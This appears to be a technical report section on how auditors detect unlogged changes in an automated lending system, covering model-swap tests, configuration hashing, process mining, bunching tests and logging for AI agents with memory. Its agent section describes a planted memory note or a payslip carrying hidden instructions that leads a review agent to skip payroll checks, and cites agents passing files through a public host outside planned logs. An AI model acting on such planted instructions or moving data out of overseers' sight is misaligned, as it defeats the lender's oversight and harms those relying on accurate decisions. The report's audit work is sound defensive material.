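| Advertised model and reply length | Swaps detected with 200 requests | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 30 tokens | 89% | 0.3% |
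| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 400 tokens | 100% | 6.9% |

In the Qwen rows, the substitute was the model's previous release, served by an outside provider. When that release came from its developer's own platform, the test detected at most 7% of swaps on long replies, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies replaced. A lender therefore couldn't rely on this test to detect that its provider had gone back to the previous release. The test requires a copy of the advertised model's weights. Its authors work for TokenRhythm Technologies.

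An alarm from any of these tests doesn't prove that the model changed. *AgentProv* (2026) scanned 75 interfaces and found that 44% departed from the model's official format for wrapping a user's text, some of them by adding hidden prompts. A prompt of a single space made the two-sample test report a different model in three of five cases. Hidden prompts are still worth finding for the lender, because they can change a label just as a new model can.

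Once a provider retires a model, the lender can't re-run old decisions with it. Daily tests would at least identify the day of the change. The auditor could then treat differences after that day as possible version mismatches.

### Comparing approved settings with live ones

The lender controls its own model file, rules, cut-off and prompts, so it can check them directly. When it approves a release, it can hash each file and give the hashes to someone outside the engineering team. If an engineer later changes the cut-off from 620 to 600, the live file's hash will no longer match the approved one. The lender can't tell from the hash what changed, so it should also keep the approved files to compare line by line.

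Hashing the settings that the program is using is better than hashing the file on disk, because the program may have loaded its settings hours ago or a feature switch may override them. If the program also writes the hash beside every decision, an engineer can't avoid detection by restoring the file before the next check. A tampered program could still log the approved hash while using another cut-off, but re-running the decisions with the approved settings would expose any that the other cut-off changed.

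Configuration drift is a difference between the declared and live settings. Research on it mostly concerns cloud systems, where engineers describe the servers, networks and permissions they want in text files, and a tool such as Terraform creates those resources. Drift detectors compare those files with what is running. *RIVA* (2026) attributes drift to manual fixes, emergency changes and automatic scaling, and to faults that create a resource with the wrong settings without reporting an error.

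Many of these changes are legitimate. In interviews for *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), staff at a major cloud provider described engineers who bypassed the declared files to handle emergencies, tune performance or add temporary monitoring. This caused drift when nobody copied the changes back into the files. At the lender, an engineer could similarly lower the cut-off to test a repair and forget to restore it.

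If a detector reports every such change, staff may start to ignore it. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, sorts drift into four levels of risk according to the type of resource and the setting that changed. Filtering by risk removed 73% of alerts across more than 150 Terraform workspaces and kept 94% of the security-relevant changes, but the other 6% could include one an auditor needs. General security rules are also unlikely to rate the loan cut-off as high-risk, even though that single number in the lender's settings decides who gets a loan. The lender should therefore add a rule that always reports changes to the cut-off, model and prompts.

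### The change to Grok's prompt

A settings change of this kind bypassed xAI's review process in May 2025. xAI dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, in an account partly reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. According to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the new prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then posted about "white genocide" in South Africa without citing research or sources.

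People noticed the change through Grok's public posts, and xAI published its explanation on 16 May, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A lender's decisions are private, so a similar change to its payslip reader could go unnoticed for much longer.

xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site that keeps a dated history of every version of a file, so that the public could review each change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI didn't disclose who had made the change or how.

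The GitHub history records the prompts that xAI publishes, which may not be the ones Grok is using. If an employee changed only the live prompt, the published copy would stay the same. Users could ask Grok for its prompt, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that the answer would be unreliable because language models can make things up. xAI could let an outside auditor detect such a change by logging a hash of the live prompt with every reply, which the auditor could compare with a hash of the published version.

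Outsiders could also monitor Grok with a test such as B3IT. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents with Grok's prompts in 2025 as a reason to monitor interfaces. However, their controlled tests changed only the models' weights, not their prompts.

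## Finding interventions from order, timing and statistical patterns

Re-running a decision checks its result but not the steps the case went through. A loan decision can be correct even though somebody skipped a required approval. An auditor can look for such cases by examining the order and timing of the logged steps. Other interventions appear only as a pattern across thousands of cases.

### Missing and unexpected steps

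Conformance checking compares the logged steps of a case with a model of how the process should run. It comes from process mining, which studies business processes through the records their software keeps. According to *Conformance checking* (Dunzer, Stierle and colleagues, 2019), the comparison requires every event to have a case identifier, an activity name and a timestamp. The lender's steps are spread over several systems, so the auditor first joins the decision log and the bookings by application number.

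Suppose the lender requires a second underwriter to confirm any override on a loan above €20,000. One such loan has these steps:

| Step in the log | Step in the model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receive application | Receive application | Match |
| Compute score | Compute score | Match |
| Decline | Decline | Match |
| Override | Override | Match |
| | Second underwriter confirms | Only in the model |
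| Change applicant's bank account | | Only in the log |
| Book loan | Book loan | Match |

This pairing is called an alignment. The second underwriter's confirmation appears only in the model, so either nobody confirmed the override or the log has no entry for the confirmation. The auditor can't tell which from the alignment and has to ask the underwriters. The change of bank account appears only in the log, so somebody made a change that the process doesn't include, perhaps to correct a typing error or to divert the money.

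A case can usually be aligned with the model in several ways. The software gives each unmatched step a penalty and chooses the alignment with the lowest total. If every unmatched step has a penalty of 1, the alignment above has a total of 2.

The cheapest alignment isn't always what happened. The applicant who scored 598 wanted a small loan, and the joined records show a decline followed by a payout. The model allows two routes after a decline, which give two explanations:

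- Somebody overrode the decline and the log has no entry for it. One step is unmatched, so the cost is 1.
- The lender should have sent a rejection letter, but somebody paid out the loan instead. The letter and the payout are both unmatched, so the cost is 2.

The software will report a missing override entry, which makes an unauthorised payout look like a clerical slip. The auditor should treat the alignment as a list of discrepancies and investigate whether someone authorised the payout without logging it or nobody authorised it at all.

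She should also be wary of summary scores, which can look excellent even when some loans are unexplained. Dunzer and colleagues describe a common one, fitness, as the share of cases that the model can reproduce. If only the 14 unexplained loans fail to fit, the lender's fitness for the day is 0.9986.

A process model can include more than the order of steps. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) lists the people responsible for each step, the documents they use and the time limits, but most of the 37 publications that Dunzer and colleagues reviewed focused on order. A check of order alone would pass an override by an underwriter who had no authority to make it. It would also pass a loan approved using an inflated income or a lowered cut-off, because those interventions leave the sequence of steps unchanged.

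### Sorting the deviations

Many deviations are harmless. *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (Grohs, Cordes and Rehse, 2025) gives a fixed order for sorting them, based on 32 earlier papers and interviews with six practitioners. The analyst first checks whether the log is wrong, for example because it shows a logout without a login. The next checks are whether the process model is wrong and whether the case was a justified exception that the model left out. The remaining cases are true deviations, which the analyst groups by similarity to judge whether they help or harm the business.

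Grohs and colleagues recommend filtering out logging errors, since nothing went wrong in the actual process. That makes sense for a manager who wants to improve the process, but an auditor looking for unlogged interventions should keep these errors. A missing entry is what she is trying to find, and she can't yet know that the underlying action was harmless.

Software that repairs logs creates a similar problem. Most repair methods surveyed in *Graph-based Event Log Repair* (2025) fill in missing activities, some by using neural networks to predict what probably happened. The paper's own method, SANAGRAPH, also fills in other kinds of missing values. The auditor can use a predicted entry to decide where to search, but it isn't evidence that the step took place. If the lender repaired its log before an audit, the software might insert the confirmation that the second underwriter never gave,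 so the auditor should ask for the unrepaired log.

### When nobody has written down the process

Some work has no prescribed order. *Online Soft Conformance Checking* (Burattin, 2022) gives the example of hospital departments where doctors decide what to do in each situation. Its method learns from past cases how often one step follows another, or how often one person hands work to another. It then scores new cases by how common their transitions are.

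The lender's model declines 3,800 applications on the day under examination, and underwriters turn 90 of those into approvals. An override therefore follows 2.4% of declines and a rejection letter follows the rest. No payout directly follows a decline in the log. To allow for legitimate steps that the past cases happen not to include, Burattin mixes the learned probabilities P with a table P′ that treats every next step as equally likely:

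S = αP + (1 − α)P′

The weight α is between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the past cases more influence. If there are five possible next steps, each has a probability of 0.2 in P′.

| Next step after a decline | Learned probability | Mixed, α = 0.9 | Mixed, α = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| Payout without an override | 0 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

With α at 0.9, an unauthorised payout looks only half as likely as an ordinary override, so the two are hard to tell apart. At 0.99, it looks less than a tenth as likely. But a high α produces more false alarms when the past cases don't represent normal work well.

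Burattin averages the probabilities over a case because multiplying them would penalise long cases, but averaging can hide a single improbable step. If 19 of a case's 20 transitions have a probability of 0.9, one with a probability of 0.002 lowers the average only from 0.90 to about 0.86. An auditor looking for individual interventions should also check the lowest probability in each case.

The method also learns to treat any intervention that was already common as normal. If loan officers have always sent difficult cases to one database administrator, the method will give that handover a high probability, so it won't stand out.

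### Workarounds in hospital records

The best evidence on finding human interventions this way comes from hospitals, where staff often depart from procedure to get their work done. Such a departure is called a workaround if it is deliberate and still aims at the procedure's goal. *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, by van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues, excludes fraud and mistakes from this definition, but either could leave similar traces.

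Their framework, SWORD, has 22 patterns that may indicate a workaround. The patterns cover the order of steps, the data, the people involved and the timing. Sixteen come from earlier research, and the other six from 81 workarounds observed in healthcare. The group first tried three of the patterns on records from the University Medical Center Utrecht, a Dutch hospital with about 12,000 employees.

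The first pattern was a very short time between entries. Staff are supposed to record each patient's measurements before moving to the next. One employee recorded heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, oxygen and temperature for five patients between 8:58:07 and 9:00:53. Nobody could measure five patients in under three minutes, so the employee must have taken the measurements earlier and typed them in together. Such batches were more common at the start and end of shifts. At the lender, the same pattern might be a loan officer entering thirty "phoned-in" incomes within two minutes.

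The second pattern was a long delay between an event and its entry in the log. The researchers examined 10,118 measurements from about a day and found outliers in the delays for common measurement types. They couldn't tell whether these were workarounds, mistakes or something else without asking an expert. Staff usually typed the measurement time themselves, so the delays were uncertain.

The third pattern was one person doing work that should involve two. In the emergency department, a nurse and a physician should both see each patient. The group examined a year of registrations and found 5,460 with both steps, and in every one the log listed the same person for both.

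van der Waal and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that staff might not follow the procedure, or that the procedure was not what they had assumed. The way the software stored the data could also explain it. When the group later extracted events from the department's system, the table named no staff member for either step, so the earlier names may have come from another field. Before accusing 5,460 pairs of colleagues of signing for each other, an auditor should ask two people to enter a test case and see what the log records.

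Comparing cases with the average would never have revealed the third result, because every case looked the same. The group found it only because it knew that two people should be involved. The same problem arises with any control that staff routinely ignore. Van der Waal and colleagues note that an effective workaround can become more common than the official procedure.

In a later trial, the group applied nine patterns to one week of records from the same hospital. For most patterns, the software ranked cases by how many standard deviations they were from the average, and one expert from each department reviewed the most unusual cases.

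| Department | Cases | Events | Types of workaround the expert recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency department | 341 | 7,764 | 7 |
| Cerebrovascular ward | 31 | 2,148 | 4 |

The experts recognised eight of these 11 types from summaries of the top-ranked cases and the other three from the full record of a single case. Each interview took about an hour and a half, compared with 20 to 30 hours of experts' time in earlier studies that relied on interviews and observation. The group counted types of workaround rather than confirmed cases, so the trial doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

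Some of the workarounds involved false records. On weekends, staff couldn't easily register a new patient who was going straight to a ward, so they falsely recorded an emergency department admission to get a patient number. The missing "seen by nurse" entry revealed this workaround. When the department was busy, nurses also sent patients home before completing checks that the software required. They listed these patients as being elsewhere in the hospital until someone had time to fill in the checks, and some visits appeared to last more than three days.

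Most of the top-ranked cases had unusually high values. A visit can't last less than zero minutes but can last for days, so short visits are never many standard deviations below the average. Suppose an override at the lender takes 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. A script that overrides a case in one second is only 0.8 standard deviations below the average and would rank low. The auditor should also flag any override faster than a fixed minimum, such as the time a person needs to open the payslip.

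Reviewing a separate ranking for every pattern is tedious, so *Whetting the SWORD* (2024) combined the patterns in one statistical model. The model selected cases for an expert to label and learned from the labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of workarounds that the model finds, settled at about 0.75 after only 10 to 15 labelled cases. If both shares are 75%, one alarm in four is false and the model misses one workaround in four. This result comes from a single hospital, and the model would need new labels at a lender.

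These methods can't find a workaround that leaves no data. Nurses at the hospital sometimes phoned the pharmacy about a prescription instead of checking the system, and the log had no entry for the call. The lender has the same problem when staff confirm incomes by phone.

### Bunching at a cut-off

If nobody can control an applicant's score precisely, scores just below the lender's cut-off of 620 should be about as common as scores just above it. If officers raise scores that narrowly miss the cut-off, the lender will have too few scores just below it and too many just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

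Suppose that on one day, 150 applicants score from 610 to 619 and 248 score from 620 to 629. That makes 398 applicants, so an even split would put 199 in each group. If each applicant is equally likely to fall on either side, the standard deviation is

√(398 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 9.97

The upper group has 49 more applicants than expected, which is 4.9 standard deviations (49 / 9.97). A split at least this uneven would occur by chance on about one in a million such days.

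Moving one applicant across the line takes one from the lower group and adds one to the upper group, so the simplest estimate is that officers moved about 49 applicants, assuming all of them came from just below 620. The auditor can't tell which of the 248 they are, but she can compare all 248 applications with the payslips.

An even split is only an approximation, because the number of applicants may rise or fall with the score even without interventions. If scores in the 620s were naturally 5% more common than scores in the 610s, the auditor should expect 194 applicants in the 610s and 204 in the 620s, and the excess would still be 4.4 standard deviations. But an even split would be badly wrong where the distribution is steep.

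McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, solves this with a test that allows for the slope:

1. Sort the scores into narrow bins, with no bin crossing the cut-off.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the heights of the bins on each side separately, giving more weight to bins near the cut-off.
3. Extend both curves to the cut-off and compare their heights there.

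The test measures the jump as

θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

where f⁺ is the estimated height just above the cut-off and f⁻ is the height just below it. If nobody manipulated the scores, θ should be close to zero. Dividing θ by its standard error gives the number of standard deviations, as in the simpler version.

In a well-studied example, teachers in New York used to grade the Regents high-school exams at their own schools, and state rules required them to re-score some exams that had just missed a pass. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. The bunching of scores just above the cut-offs disappeared after reforms ended the re-scoring and moved grading away from students' own schools.

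The bunching ended with the reforms, which is stronger evidence than the bunching alone. Similarly, the jump in scoring trials at the European bank moved when the bank moved its cut-off. The lender could also test for jumps at 600 and 640, where nothing changes for the applicant. If it finds similar jumps there, the one at 620 probably has another cause.

Several innocent causes can produce bunching:

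- Staff may check near misses more carefully and correct only the errors that cost the applicant a loan. Every correction is accurate, but applicants who passed because of an error keep their scores.
- Applicants may learn the rule and pay off a credit card before applying. Their scores have really improved.
- An online calculator may tell people whether they would pass, so that those just below 620 never apply.
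- A scoring formula that adds whole points for each answer may produce some totals more often than others.

The first of these is still an intervention, and the lender should log it. For the others, the auditor can compare the final figures with the payslips. They should match if nobody changed the figures.

An officer who manipulates only a few cases is hard to detect. If she lifts two applicants a day over the cutoff, the excess on one day is 0.2 standard deviations. Pooling data across days helps slowly, because the excess grows with the number of days and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days. After 100 days, the excess would reach 2 standard deviations.

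Some manipulation leaves no jump. An officer can inflate an income enough to raise the score to 660, well above the cut-off. If one officer moves applicants above the cut-off while another moves the same number below it, the two effects cancel out. Overrides don't create a jump either, because they change the decision but not the score.

### Sudden changes over time

A change of settings can shift the lender's daily totals. The model normally approves about 6,200 of 10,000 applications a day. If the mix of applicants is the same every day, the daily number of approvals has a standard deviation of about 49. Lowering the cut-off to 600 for an afternoon adds about 65 approvals, or 1.3 standard deviations, which is too few to stand out on one day.

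If the engineer does it every afternoon, the auditor can add up the differences. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, after n days is

S_n = (x_1 − 6,200) + (x_2 − 6,200) + … + (x_n − 6,200)

where x_1 is the number of approvals on the first day. Normal days sometimes fall above 6,200 and sometimes below it, so the sum stays fairly near zero. Once the engineer starts lowering the cut-off, the sum rises by about 65 a day. After ten days it is about 650, while its standard deviation from chance alone is only 153. The excess is then 4.2 standard deviations, and the day on which the sum began to climb indicates when the change started.

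Real daily totals vary more than this because the mix of applicants changes. An advertising campaign, a new broker or a public holiday can also change the approval rate. The auditor should therefore estimate a separate normal level for each day of the week and set the alarm threshold from past data.

A comparison group can help rule out outside causes that affect all branches. If approvals rise by 80 a day at one branch and by 15 at similar branches, those shared causes don't explain the difference of 65. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the intervention, approvals at the first branch would have changed by the same amount as at the others.

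Neither method can find a few changed cases. The 14 loans without a logged approval amount to only 0.3 standard deviations of the daily total. A gradual change is also hard to separate from normal drift. If an engineer lowered the cut-off by one point a month, a threshold that the auditor refitted every month would fall with it.

### What outsiders could infer about X

Outsiders sometimes have to use these methods without logs. In July 2024, posts by Elon Musk, who owns the social network X, suddenly began to attract far more views. Graham and Andrejevic, two researchers at Australian universities, asked whether X had changed its software to favour him.

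*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes a study that used CUSUM to find when engagement with Musk's posts changed. The date coincided with his endorsement of Donald Trump on 13 July. The researchers then compared his account with other prominent accounts. Before that date, his posts already averaged about 4.43 million more views than theirs. Afterwards, his posts gained about 6.4 million views beyond the increase on the other accounts, which the study reported as a rise of 138%.

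The second part compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts from 1 January to 25 October 2024. It dated the change to 14 July. The Republican-leaning accounts gained about 952,300 additional views after the endorsement, but the change in retweets did not differ significantly between the two groups. The evidence of political bias was therefore weaker than the evidence that engagement with Musk's own account changed.

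The main objection is that a gunman tried to assassinate Trump on the same day, shortly before Musk endorsed him. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the paper never mentions the attack, although Graham and Andrejevic mention it in their article about the research. The attack and the endorsement could have brought more people to X, especially people who like Musk. Comparing Musk's account with others doesn't remove this effect, because the news gave people a particular reason to read his posts.

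Pixel Envy has other objections to the paper. It was an unpublished working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and its party comparison used only ten accounts. The Democratic-leaning accounts belonged to politicians, while the Republican-leaning ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr. These groups might respond differently to an attack on a candidate even if X treated them identically. X had also restricted researchers' access to its data, so the researchers couldn't be sure they had collected every post.

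They also used the same data to choose the date and to measure the change at that date. This tends to exaggerate a jump, because the method picks the date where the data change most. The problem is less serious here because the date matches a known event, but that event is also the most obvious innocent explanation for the jump.

Graham later reported that retweets of Musk's posts rose by 238% and likes by 186%, compared with 138% for views. If these percentages are comparable, retweets per view rose by about 42%. If X had shown his posts to more people at random, retweets per view would probably have stayed the same or fallen. The rise therefore suggests a more interested audience, but X could also have caused it by changing its software to show his posts to more of the people most likely to share them.

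X had published code for its recommendation system, and Pixel Envy found no public changes to it since July 2023. This doesn't settle the matter, because the live code may have differed from the published version, as may also have been true of Grok's prompts.

On this evidence, engagement with Musk's account probably changed sharply in mid-July, but an outsider can't tell whether anyone at X caused it. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the paper, told Iyer that it was hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm". A dated record of X's ranking settings could be enough to resolve this if someone outside the company held a copy.

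Experiments can establish more about what the software does. One field experiment randomised people's exposure to X's algorithmic feed. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, judged that it gave credible evidence that the feed can influence some political attitudes. Because exposure was randomised, the news affected both groups equally and couldn't explain a difference between them. But the experiment measured the feed's effect during the study and couldn't show whether someone had changed the feed on a particular day in 2024.

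Similarly, a journalist studying the lender from outside might find that approvals through one broker doubled in June, but she couldn't tell from the totals whether somebody had changed a setting or the broker had found better customers.

### Models that learn what is normal

The tests so far require the auditor to decide what to look for. Learned anomaly detection instead trains a model on past records and flags new ones to which the model assigns a low probability. It can catch interventions of a kind nobody listed in advance, but it also flags anything else that is rare.

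DeepLog, which Du, Li and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best-known early system for detecting anomalies in software logs. It replaces each log line with its type, so "Loan 48213 booked" and "Loan 48214 booked" become the same event. A neural network then uses the most recent events to estimate the probability of each possible next one. DeepLog raises an alarm if the actual next event isn't among the few most likely. On a public log from HDFS, a file-storage system, it had an F1 score of 96%.

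Later research suggests that such scores partly reflect easy test data. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) examined HDFS and other popular datasets in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets Used for Evaluation of Sequence-based Anomaly Detection Techniques*. They found that most anomalies had little to do with the order of events, and that simple methods could detect many of them. For example, if an anomalous sequence contains a type of event that never occurs in normal ones, a program can find it by checking for new event types.

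An intervention at the lender is unlikely to be so obvious, because an engineer who uses an ordinary repair script produces only familiar types of event. Before buying a detector, the lender should compare it with two simple rules, one that flags new types of event and one that flags unusually long or short cases. If the detector does no better than these rules on the lender's own data, its neural network adds nothing. The lender should also train the detector on earlier days and test it on later ones, since mixing the days would let it train on events that happened after the ones it is tested on.

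Accounting entries need a different model because each entry is a set of fields rather than a sequence of events. In *Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to compress and then rebuild each journal entry. The network learns common combinations of fields, such as the accounts that a department normally uses. It rebuilds unusual combinations less accurately, so a large error flags an entry as a possible anomaly.

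They tested the method on two real sets of entries with planted anomalies. The F1 scores were about 33% and 17%, much lower than DeepLog's. A detector would score 33% if, for example, it found half of the anomalies and three in four of its alarms were false. The low scores suggest how difficult the problem becomes when anomalies are very rare and normal entries vary a lot. They don't show that DeepLog is the better method, because the tasks differ.

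More recent systems use language models. *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that takes a new case and retrieves the most similar past cases with known deviations. It gives a language model these cases and the most common sequences in the log, then prompts it to identify any undesired behaviour. The model can name the specific problem, such as a skipped receipt of goods, whereas an autoencoder gives only an error score. The same approach could be used to examine an AI agent's tool calls.

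The researchers tried the system on a real purchasing log from a 2019 process-mining competition. Nobody knew which cases contained true deviations, so the researchers discussed three examples instead of calculating an error rate. The examples show that the system can produce plausible findings on real data, but they don't show how many deviations it misses.

An auditor also shouldn't treat every repeated step as suspicious. In the purchasing log's third most frequent sequence, staff recorded the receipt of goods twice for one order, perhaps because the goods came in two deliveries. A fixed rule against duplicates would flag this sequence every time, while a model trained on the log would learn that it is normal.

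Learned models are weakest against someone who imitates routine work. If an underwriter's login makes several overrides on most afternoons, one more from the same login, with an ordinary amount and a common reason, will look normal. Past interventions can also make new ones look normal. If staff inflated incomes in the spreadsheet throughout the training period, the model will learn the inflated figures, and an accurate income may stand out instead.

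## What to log when an AI agent keeps state

Past interventions can also affect an AI agent's later decisions, because an agent may save a note today and act on it next week. The lender's scoring model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one application to the next, so an auditor with the logged inputs and the right model version can re-run a decision without looking at any other case. A stateful agent's actions depend on memory, files or other state kept from earlier ones, so it can respond differently to the same request on two days even if nobody has changed the model.

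### Why requests and replies are not enough

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, write an agent's choice of its next action as

a_t = π(h_t, G, T)

Here a_t is the action at step t, G is the task, T is the set of tools, and π is the agent's way of choosing, which in practice means the language model and its settings. The history h_t contains every earlier action a and its result o:

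h_t = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

A log of requests and replies records the task and the final answer but omits the history, so an auditor who re-ran the agent from that log would give it a different input. The formula also covers only one task. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, those notes are inputs too, as are any messages from other agents.

The language model inside an agent is usually stateless, so the harness gives it a new context for every call, containing the standing instructions, the task, earlier tool results and any notes from memory. A log of these contexts shows what the model received but not how each part got there. A note in the context looks the same whether the agent, an administrator or another agent wrote it.

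Some providers run the whole agent and store the conversation themselves. The lender then sends only its new message and a conversation identifier, so even a complete log of its requests lacks most of what the model received.

### A note on day 1 and an approval on day 9

Suppose the lender's review agent re-examines declined applications that scored between 600 and 619. If a payslip shows more income than the application does, the agent asks a payroll service to confirm that the payslip is genuine. It then computes a new score and, if that is 620 or more, overrides the decline through underwriter 27's login. The harness adds a file of the agent's notes to the context at the start of every review.

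On day 1, a new note appears in the file: "Payslips from Halden Freight need no check." On day 9, the agent reviews an applicant who works there. The application lists a monthly income of €2,400 and has a score of 611. The applicant has forged a payslip for €2,600, which raises the score to 624. The agent overrides the decline without checking the payslip with the payroll service.

Most of the earlier tests find nothing wrong. The override has a log entry, the loan matches that entry, and a re-run with €2,600 gives 624 again. Even a comparison with the payslip shows no mismatch, because the payslip is the false document.

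| Log | Day 1, if the agent saved the note | Day 1, if an administrator edited the file | Day 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests and replies | An ordinary review | Nothing | "Review this application", then "Approved, payslip shows €2,600" |
| Tool calls | A call that saves the note | Nothing | The agent opens the payslip and submits the override, with no call to the payroll service |
| Versioned memory log | The note's text, saved by the review agent | The note's text, saved by administrator 3 | The agent reads a version that includes the note |

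An auditor could find the missing payroll check in the tool-call log. Liu and colleagues built TraceAegis for this kind of search. It learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls, then flags runs that break the order or don't make sense for the task. The researchers collect the calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools, because an agent's prompts and reasoning are often confidential. TraceAegis had F1 scores of 0.93 on a healthcare test set and 0.96 on a corporate procurement test set, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. The researchers built both sets themselves, so the scores may not carry over to other agents.

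TraceAegis also keeps every relationship it learns, whatever later data shows. If the lender trained it while the note was in use, it could keep accepting reviews without a payroll check after somebody deleted the note. The tool-call log also doesn't record why the agent skipped the check, so the auditor might blame a model error and re-run the case with today's notes, which could give a different result.

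If administrator 3 added the note, that single edit acts as an override in every later case where the note changes the outcome. If the agent reviews three applicants from Halden Freight a day, it reviews 90 applications in 30 days without checking any payslips. The decision log lists underwriter 27 as the source of each approval and has no record of the administrator. The auditor can use the memory log to find the edit and list all 90 applications.

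This works only if the administrator edits the notes through software that logs the change. If the notes are in a plain text file, the administrator can change them in a text editor, and the memory log will have no entry. To catch this, the harness can hash the notes every time it reads them and compare the result with the hash from the last logged write. If the two differ, somebody changed the notes without logging the change.

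A check at every read catches any note the agent used, including short-lived ones that an hourly snapshot can miss. It misses notes the agent never read, but those can't have affected a decision. Somebody who controls the harness could turn the check off, so the lender should also send the hashes to a person outside the engineering team.

### What to record

A useful record of an agent's work needs more fields than an ordinary override entry.

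| Field | Example from day 9 | What the auditor can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context as the model received it | Instructions, application, payslip text and notes, in order | What information the model had |
| Model and settings | Model requested, model served, temperature, and versions of the prompt and harness | Whether somebody changed the agent itself |
| Memory reads | Version 43, including the Halden Freight note | Which cases a note could have affected |
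| Memory writes | Version 42, old and new text, by administrator 3 | Who changed the memory, when and how |
| Tool calls and results | Payslip text and override confirmation | What the agent did and which steps it skipped |
| Summaries | The text before and after the harness shortened it | Whether the agent lost an instruction or a fact |
| Child agents and messages | The document reader's task and its reply | Which agent introduced an error |
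| Delegated authority | Underwriter 27's login, for scores of 600 or more | Who let the agent act, and within what limits |
| Human approvals and corrections | "None" | Whether a person reviewed or changed the case |

The author field for a memory write should record the source of the information as well as the account that saved it. On day 1, underwriter 27 might have told the agent to stop checking one applicant's payslip because she had already phoned the employer, and the agent could have saved this in a note as a general rule about Halden Freight. To work out what went wrong, the auditor needs to know both that the agent wrote the note and that the underwriter's correction prompted it. The source could also be a document. Liu and colleagues warn that the result of a tool call may contain hidden instructions to the agent, and a payslip could contain an instruction to save such a note.

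Summaries need their own field because they can change an instruction without anybody editing it. When a long review nears the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, many harnesses have the model summarise the earlier steps and continue from the summary. Suppose the original instruction is that payslips from Halden Freight need no check "this week, while the payroll service is down", and the summary leaves out the quoted part. The temporary exception then becomes permanent, and if the log contains only the summary, the auditor will think somebody gave the agent a permanent rule.

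The review agent may also hand work to a child agent, such as a document reader, and receive only a short answer. If the reader replies "payslip verified" after checking only the spelling, the error is in the reader's run. Each child agent therefore needs a full record with a link to the agent that started it. Agents can also share state by routes that nobody planned to log. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which agents that couldn't read each other's files passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service.

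Delegated authority is permission to act for someone else. The entry should record who gave the permission, its limits and when it ends. Without the limits, the auditor can tell that the agent used underwriter 27's login but not whether the bank's rules allowed it to approve a score of 611.

When a person approves an agent's action, the log should include what was on the person's screen. If an underwriter clicks "approve" on a screen that says "Income confirmed by payslip" but doesn't mention that the agent skipped the payroll check, the underwriter hasn't approved skipping it. When nobody reviews a case, the software should write "none" in the reviewer field instead of leaving it empty.

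### Rebuilding the memory as it was

A database usually stores only current values. In event sourcing, the software instead saves every change in order and works out the current state from the list. If M_n is the memory after change number n, and e_n is that change, then

M_n = f(M_{n−1}, e_n)

where f is the code that applies a change. To recover the memory at an earlier time, the auditor starts with the first version and applies the changes up to that time.

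| Version | Time | Change | Author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 | Day 1, 08:50 | Add note A: "Seasonal workers need two payslips" | Review agent |
| 42 | Day 1, 09:12 | Add note B: "Payslips from Halden Freight need no check" | Administrator 3 |
| 43 | Day 6, 16:30 | Change "two" to "three" in note A | Underwriter 27 |
| 44 | Day 12, 10:05 | Delete note B | Administrator 3 |

An auditor who opens the notes on day 14 finds no mention of Halden Freight. The software recorded the deletion as a new change and kept the earlier ones, so she can apply the changes up to version 43 and recover the memory the agent used on day 9, with both notes in it.

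Rebuilding the agent's memory becomes slow when the list of changes is long. If an agent changes its memory 500 times a day, a year's list has 182,500 changes. The lender can save a full copy of the memory, called a checkpoint, every night. The auditor then starts from the last checkpoint before the decision and applies at most one day's changes.

The auditor can also use checkpoints to look for unlogged edits, just as she tests a database's change feed against nightly snapshots. If administrator 3 added note B in a text editor, the note will be in that night's checkpoint but missing from the memory she rebuilds from the logged changes.

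The auditor has to use the version of f that was running at the time. For example, if an update in June made the harness merge similar notes, rebuilding May's memory with June's code may produce notes that the agent never had.

Rebuilding the agent's memory doesn't reproduce the model's decisions, because the rebuilding code reads each past action from the log instead of calling the model. If the auditor calls the model with the restored context, it may output a different action because of sampling or rounding, or the provider may have retired the model. She can still use the restored context to see what information the model had.

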